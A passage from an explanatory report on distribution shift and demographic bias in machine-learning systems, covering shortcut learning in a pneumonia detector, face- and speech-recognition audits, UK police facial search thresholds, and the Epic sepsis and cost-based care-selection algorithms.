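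These explanations are plausible, but the test could not confirm them because nobody retrained the commercial systems on a different mix of training data. The photographs might also differ in ways that make recognition harder for any system. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with typical pictures of the same objects and recorded differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden.

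Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street names some objects by their use, so a pot that a poor family uses to keep food cool can be labelled "refrigerator", and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) records both what an object is and what people use it for. A straw mat that was labelled only "bed" is now labelled "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping".

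Researchers who test ImageNet models on Dollar Street face a similar problem, because these models can output only ImageNet's categories. The conversion list in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs "salt" with "salt shaker" and "medication" with "medicine cabinet". If a family keeps its salt in a bag, the photo may contain no salt shaker. Such labels probably exaggerate the gap in accuracy between rich and poor homes, though they cannot explain why a system labels soap as food.

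The commercial scores date from February 2019, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current systems. Anyone who repeats the test with a newer system will still have to deal with the labelling problem.

### How a hospital became a sign of pneumonia

Testing a medical system at a new hospital can reveal that it has learned the wrong thing. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues cite as an example of reliance on an accidental cue. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH collection, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it.

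| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high score, 0.931, on held-out X-rays from the same pool, but on X-rays from either hospital alone it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital. It had learned something that helps only when the two hospitals' X-rays are mixed.

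The cause was a difference in disease rates. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

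The X-rays also contained signs of where they came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal token in the corner was one clue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the source. When they divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify it as an NIH image with at least 95% confidence.

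A network fits the training data better if it combines these two facts. Suppose a faint shadow on the lung is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At Mount Sinai, where a third of the images are positive, a patient with the shadow has a 61% chance of having pneumonia, compared with 3.5% at NIH. Scoring the same shadow much higher on a Mount Sinai image is therefore correct for those two hospitals, and it reduces the network's average error on the pooled training data.

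A model that relies on the hospital to predict pneumonia also scores well on a held-out test from the same pool. About 92% of the pool's pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If we pick one image of each kind at random, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from NIH, so ranking them by hospital gives the right order. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. A program that uses only the hospital would therefore have an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

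The hospital cue is useless in Indiana because every image there comes from the same new source. The pooled network's AUC on those images was 0.815, still higher than that of the two networks each trained on data from a single hospital, so pooling may have helped. The harm was that the developers would have expected an AUC of 0.931.

To confirm the explanation, Zech and colleagues changed only the pneumonia rate in each hospital's data. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

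| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals, pooled | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, knowing which hospital an patient came from didn't help predict the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at those hospitals and the worse it seemed to score in Indiana. But the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each Indiana score has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, and the decline could be partly due to chance.

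A hospital that trains a system only on its own patients can have the same problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always identify whether an X-ray came from a ward or from the emergency department, which used a different make of scanner. The pneumonia rate was 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department.

Some models do well on data from other places. *CheXpedition* (2020) tested ten leading chest X-ray models on outside data and found that they did as well as or better than the average radiologist. Their average AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.916 when they read photographs of X-rays instead of the original files. These results do not contradict those of Zech and colleagues, because a model can match radiologists at a new hospital and still do worse there than where it was trained. But they show that a model can still be useful after such a drop.

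### Where the patients come from

If hospitals differ this much, it matters how many of them supply data. Stanford HAI (2020), an AI institute at Stanford University, reviewed deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019 that used patient data to train diagnostic programs. Among the US studies whose patients the researchers could trace to particular states, 71% used data from at least one of California, Massachusetts and New York, and about 60% used data only from those states, which are home to about a fifth of Americans. Thirty-four states supplied no patients.

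The finding concerns coverage, and the researchers did not test whether the programs made more mistakes on patients from the missing states. The state itself is unlikely to matter, since two hospitals in New York may differ more in their scanners and patients than one in New York and one in Ohio. The sample was also small, at 56 studies according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. That paper tested a program for reading brain scans on a much wider range of places, with scans from 44 states for bleeding in the brain and 40 for blocked arteries.

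Newer reviews find similar concentration worldwide. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in March 2026, covered 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use. Of the 164 that reported where their patients lived, 29% drew them from China and 19% from the United States. Only 5% drew them from lower-middle-income countries, and none drew them from low-income countries.

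A hospital often cannot find out whether a program's training data included patients like its own. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 clinical AI studies and found that 84% did not report patients' ethnicity and 31% did not report their gender. Reporting was better in the American studies, but 44% of those still left out ethnicity. A hospital in this position can learn more from testing the program on its own patients than from reading about the training data.

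### When old and new scores rise together

Researchers who develop new methods need standard tests of this kind. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, then doctoral students at Stanford University, and their colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets for such tests. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Devil’s in the Data* (2022), the team considered where people might use a model and looked for data that varied in the relevant ways, such as location, type of camera and time of day. Tests of this sort keep whole hospitals or cameras out of the training data instead of shuffling all the images together. The differences between the training and test data occur in practice, unlike the artificial pixelation in the images that D'Amour's team used.

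Such tests might seem unnecessary if the model with the best ordinary test score is also the best elsewhere. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, it nearly always was. Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy followed closely from its old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old pictures therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new ones. The models ranged from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best models of 2018, and their ranking was nearly the same on both tests.

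Recht and colleagues offer a simple model as one possible explanation. In it, every picture has a difficulty and every program has a skill, and a program is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. Making all the pictures harder then lowers every program's score but leaves the programs' ranking unchanged.

This model assumes that programs differ only in how much of one skill they have. The assumption is reasonable for two sets of Flickr pictures of the same thousand things, but it fails when a program's score depends on a cue that is missing in the new place. In the experiment with altered disease rates, the ranking of the five pneumonia networks by AUC in Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking on the pooled hospitals. The equally accurate classifiers that D'Amour's team trained are a milder exception, because their scores diverged on degraded images.

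The exact order of the five networks in Indiana is uncertain because there were so few cases there. But the network trained on equal disease rates was the only one whose score held up in Indiana, and it clearly had the lowest score on held-out data from the training sites. A developer choosing by those held-out scores would have rejected it first.

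## Independent audits of face and speech recognition

In an independent audit, outsiders rather than developers or buyers test a finished product on a sample they have designed themselves, usually without seeing its training data. They can test things the maker had no reason to test, such as whether the product works equally well for men and women.

### Telling men from women

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It first examined two collections that researchers used for testing face-analysis programs. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, so a program could misclassify most of them and still score well on it.

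Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a coverage sample. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample. The table gives the percentage of each group whose sex the program got wrong.

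| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper defines its error rate differently, as the share of a program's answers that are wrong, but its totals add up only if the figures have the meaning given here.)

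If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, IBM's product would have been wrong about only 5% of the people in the first of the older collections, because nearly 60% of them were lighter-skinned men.

The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which might have made them harder to classify. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent and of good quality. The three products still misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and made almost no errors on lighter-skinned people. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so the error rates for that group are imprecise, but chance could not explain a gap of this size.

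None of the companies said what training data it had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in that data, but they could not test this.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points in the three companies' new versions. It was 31% for Amazon's product and 22.5% for Kairos's.

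The portraits had not changed, so the original errors were not an unavoidable result of difficult photographs. The companies may have reduced the errors by training on more varied faces, or by tuning their products to the test set, which was public by then. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that bad publicity helped, but nobody had measured those two products earlier, so they may have been improving as well.

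### Two kinds of error and a threshold

*Gender Shades* tested products that classify the face in a single photograph as male or female, though people often cite it as evidence that face recognition fails Black women. Face recognition uses different algorithms to compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ask anyone who writes about bias to say which kind of program they mean.

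Its errors are false matches and false non-matches, as in the balanced-training experiments. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that are wrongly accepted as matches, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that are wrongly rejected. Raising the threshold, the similarity score needed for a match, lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. "False positive" is a wider term that also covers a wrong person returned by a database search.

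Whether a false match or a missed match matters more depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a missed match may help a guilty person.

Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so a fair comparison of groups has to do the same. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies instead compare false non-matches at a fixed false match rate. This hides any difference in false matches, which can be very large even when the scores differ only slightly. Suppose scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and an operator sets the threshold so that 1 pair in 100,000 reaches it. If one group's scores are one standard deviation higher, about 55 of its pairs in 100,000 will reach the threshold.

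### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

NIST's 2019 study is much larger than the other audits described here. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American police mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots were labeled by race, so for the rest the team used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

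False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the high-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as high for women as for men, and higher for children and the elderly. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the pattern varied more between algorithms.

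A hundredfold difference matters most in large searches. If a program searches by comparing one photograph with each of a million others, a false match rate of one in a million produces about one wrong candidate per search, and a rate 100 times higher produces about 100. Some search programs work differently, and a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied programs of this kind with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues chose not to average results over algorithms because an operator usually runs only one and needs to know how that one behaves.

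NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that summarises its later tests, gives different causes for the two errors. False non-matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera photographs very tall or very short people at an angle if nobody adjusts it for their height. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to photographs of different people in one group than in another. NIST says one possible cause is too few examples of that group in the training data.

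The 2019 results fit the first explanation. Police take mugshots with equipment standardised to photograph people of all races well, and Black people had the lowest false non-match rate of any group in those pictures. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. But the mugshot result may have another cause, because faces age and the time between two photographs could have differed by race.

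### Algorithms developed in China

Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of the pattern, which is the study's best evidence for the second explanation. Their false match rates for East Asian faces were low, and sometimes lower than for white faces. As with the two programs that Wu and colleagues compared, every algorithm was tested on the same photographs, so the reversal must come from how the developers built or trained their algorithms. Developers in China probably train on more East Asian faces, and Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough proxy for the racial make-up of its training data.

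This is not proof, because NIST received finished algorithms and did not see their training data or retrain them. A Chinese developer may also test its designs on East Asian faces and keep the designs that do well, which could produce the same result with any training set. The mix of faces in the training data may explain only part of the result, as it did for the gap between men and women in the experiments of Albiero and colleagues.

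### Results from autumn 2026

NIST still tests new algorithms, and false match rates still differ widely between demographic groups. NIST compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with each algorithm's threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* analysed the results published on September 1, 2026. False match rates were higher for women than for men with 98.8% of algorithms. Among regional groups, they were highest for West Africans with 97.3% of algorithms, and among age groups, they were highest for people aged 65 and over with 98.2%.

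The size of the gap varies a lot between products. One of NIST's measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every group has the same false match rate and rises as false matches become concentrated in a few groups. The median was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25. Innovatrics, which tied for the fewest false non-matches on mugshots, had 0.55, and SenseTime, one of the leaders on border photographs, had 0.73, a difference that a buyer would not see in a ranking by accuracy alone.

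False non-matches have become rare in good photographs. In results from October and November 2026, SenseTime's latest algorithm failed to match 0.15% of travellers when comparing visa photographs with pictures taken at the border, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. With pictures from self-service kiosks, where people may not face the camera, its failure rate was 3.72%, about 25 times as high, though no algorithm did better on those pictures. Both figures are for a false match rate of one in a million, and neither is broken down by group.

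### The British police database

British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs, and do so roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They search with images from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. The company Cognitec made the search algorithm. The Home Office commissioned an audit of it and published the audit in December 2025 as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

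The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets. It added these to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. In the second group of searches, any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

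With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Some favourable accounts rely on figures like this. In The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, researchers argued in February 2026 that current systems are not less accurate for non-white faces, and noted that the police system finds the right identity 99% of the time. But that figure covers only searches for people in the database. The next table also covers searches for people who are not in it, and all its figures are percentages of searches.

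| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was more than 100 times as high for Black people as for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the white rate of 0.04% is no larger than its standard error. Lowering the threshold made the rates look more equal, with a ratio of about 10 at 0.75 and 4 at 0.70, but it greatly increased the number of false positives for everyone. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 found less than 1% more of the right people but raised the false positive rate for Black women from 10% to 72%.

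A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false positives, but the racial disparity now appeared in the false negatives. The algorithm found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people who were in the database.

A false positive harms somebody in the database, usually of the same race and sex as the person in the search photograph, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of these people if searches matched the mix of people whom police arrest. At 0.70, Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the top-ranked false candidates. For Asian men the shares would be 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%.

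Even this estimate assumes a database with equal numbers from each group. That design allows good comparisons between groups, but it does not represent the police database. If custody photographs resemble arrest figures, most of them show white men, who would then have more chances of a false match than in the test. The real database is also about 100 times as large, which gives every group more chances of a false match. And the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, unlike many security camera images. The test therefore shows that the algorithm performs differently across groups at some settings, but its percentages are not estimates of what happens in police work.

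### How the police and the Home Office responded

Police chiefs knew of the problem by September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and within about a month the council lowered the threshold again.

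The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because it combines correct matches with false ones. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only 8 percentage points and removed false positives from a third of the searches for absent people. The loss of correct matches could be much larger with blurred pictures. Police inspectors later found that forces often lacked the records needed to judge how well the searches worked, so forces would have struggled to measure this loss.

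The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's summary states that, at the operational setting, the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

In the same summary, the Home Office described the bias as limited to certain circumstances and pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match. It had bought a new algorithm and requested an inspection, and the police had reissued their training and guidance. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which calls the delay disappointing.

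According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. They also found that about a third of officers either wrongly thought that a match is legal evidence of identity or were unsure. Human checks are therefore a weaker safeguard than the Home Office's account suggests. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

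### The replacement, and a test in the street

The new algorithm comes from Idemia, one of the developers whose search programs had shown no detectable difference in false positives in NIST's 2019 study. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and nearly the same database for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a right person was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no false positives or false negatives for any group.

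Outside that range, differences appeared again. At a threshold low enough to give false positives in 5% of searches overall, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men, though differences by race and sex were not statistically significant. When the threshold was high enough that the algorithm missed 5% of the people it should have found, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a significant difference.

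A perfect score on this test is good evidence that the new algorithm is better than the old one, because both were tested on the same pictures. It is weaker evidence that the new one will make no errors in use. An algorithm with a false positive rate of 0.08% could produce no false positives in 3,914 independent searches, and these searches are weaker evidence than independent ones because they involved only 401 people. Poor pictures will lower the scores of correct matches, and a database of 19 million will contain more lookalikes, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may close. The Home Office plans to choose the settings from this and other evidence and to monitor the results. Police are due to get the algorithm in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

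Two audits of another police system show how much test conditions can affect measured accuracy. Essex Police used software from the company Corsight to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the dataset it had used for other police systems and found that it recognised 89% of the people it should have. The rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but the differences by race and sex were not statistically significant. University of Cambridge researchers reported on a trial in which paid actors walked past the cameras as Essex Police had set them up. At the same threshold, the system recognised 50.7% of those it should have, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

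Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the system in the Cambridge study was also significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Correct recognition is normally a benefit, but here the difference means that a Black person on the watchlist is more likely to be caught than a white person on it.

### Speech recognition

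Auditors of speech recognition usually compare a program's transcript with one made by a person. The *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the human transcript. If a person said 20 words and the program got three wrong, left out two and added one, the rate is 6/20, or 30%.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the two groups' recordings by speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five products had a substantial gap. The products got at least half the words wrong, which makes a transcript nearly useless, in 23% of excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those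 from white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Speech recognition programs typically combine an acoustic model, which identifies the sounds a speaker made, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow each other. The team picked out short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, word for word. The gap was just as large on these phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. The team concluded that the acoustic models were at fault, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

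This is a reasonable inference, but the companies had not disclosed their training data. The Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, and different research projects recorded the two groups. Regional accents and recording conditions could therefore account for part of the gap, even on identical phrases. The products date from 2019, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

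*Careless Whisper* (2024), a later audit by Koenecke and another team, tested OpenAI's speech recognition program, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these invented passages were harmful, for example because they described violence. They were more common when a recording contained long stretches without speech, as recordings of people with aphasia often do. A word error rate would hardly have revealed this, because an invented threat raises it no more than a few misheard words do.

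## Failures recorded in systems already in use

Records of a product in daily use cover the cases that actually arose, rather than those an auditor chose to test, and often include what staff did and what happened to the people concerned. But daily use differs from a developer's test in several ways at once, so a failure may come from the training sample, the labels, a design decision, or how people used the system. Investigators in the cases below had unusually good records, and they mostly traced the failures to something other than the sample.

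### A sepsis alarm trained on doctors' actions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals therefore adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and checked the alarm with data from 405,000 patient encounters. The alarm updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

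Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores from Epic's model with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

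The alarm also went off in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, less than twice the 18% it would have caught by picking the same number of patients at random. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from how Epic labelled sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted cases as sepsis if the hospital had billed them that way, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician responded to it, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The program therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised,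 at the time they recognised it. The two teams had used different definitions of sepsis, so Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

The alarm's inputs added to the problem. They included antibiotics, which made the doctor's suspicion an accidental cue, like the hospital in the pneumonia study. A patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but an alarm at that point adds nothing to what the doctor already suspects. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

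The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly at other hospitals. Across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, it detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

### Whether the sample was also at fault

The same Epic sepsis alarm worked better in some hospitals than in others, which Epic's choice of label cannot explain. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single network. Among these, the AUC was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest, at 0.72, in the two with the lowest sepsis rates, 4.0% and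 4.8%.

All nine used the same program, so the difference must come from the hospitals, their patients or their records. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic trains its programs on data from a small number of hospitals. That sample may have contained too few very sick patients. But very sick patients may also be harder for any program to sort, because many of them have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis.

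A change in patients over time may have caused another failure. The University of Michigan turned off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* mentions distribution shift as a possible reason, since Epic released the alarm before the disease existed. But it also points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital, and more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave died or were moved to intensive care.

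### The revised alarm

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model and a label based on clinical signs of infection and organ damage, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The table shows its performance when each system's threshold was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

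| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the improvement cannot be due to easier patients. But Epic had changed the model, the label and the source of the training data at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

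Local training did not make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would probably miss well over 40% of its cases if its patients resembled Michigan's.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version in the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores, so alerts could not influence treatment and thereby change which patients counted as cases. They then applied three official definitions of sepsis to the 198,494 visits and stays. With the same patients and scores, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. A hospital comparing two sepsis alarms therefore needs to know which definition each developer used.

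The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. Under the sepsis definition used to train it, its AUC was 0.89, and this did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The definition also still requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis are counted as not having it.

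The new version was less accurate in intensive care than in the emergency department, even though its training data came from the same hospitals. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.76 in intensive care and 0.90 in the emergency department. This supports the idea that sepsis is harder to predict in very sick patients, and that a better sample would not have removed all the variation between hospitals.

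False alarms remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 evaluation of 31,951 stays, found six false alerts for each true one. In August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Costs in place of illness

The American health-care program that Baumann describes is a clearer example of a misleading label. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. It ranked patients by the likely cost of their care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, along with the patients' medical records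 and costs.

The program automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

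The program did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The disparity arose because Black patients had costs about $1,800 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black and White patients.

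Suppose a program selects patients whose predicted cost of care for the next year is above $11,000. Two patients each have five chronic illnesses, but the White patient's care will cost $12,000 and the Black patient's $10,200. Even if the program predicts both costs perfectly, it will select only the White patient. Adding more Black patients to the training data would only make the $10,200 prediction more certain. An audit comparing the accuracy of the cost predictions by race would have found little wrong.

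A perfectly representative sample of patients would therefore not have fixed the problem, but a different label helped a great deal. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the same patients with the same inputs. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the program predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

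The right label still depends on the purpose. An insurer budgeting for next year needs to predict costs, and the original program did that well. The error was to treat its predictions as a measure of who needed help.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

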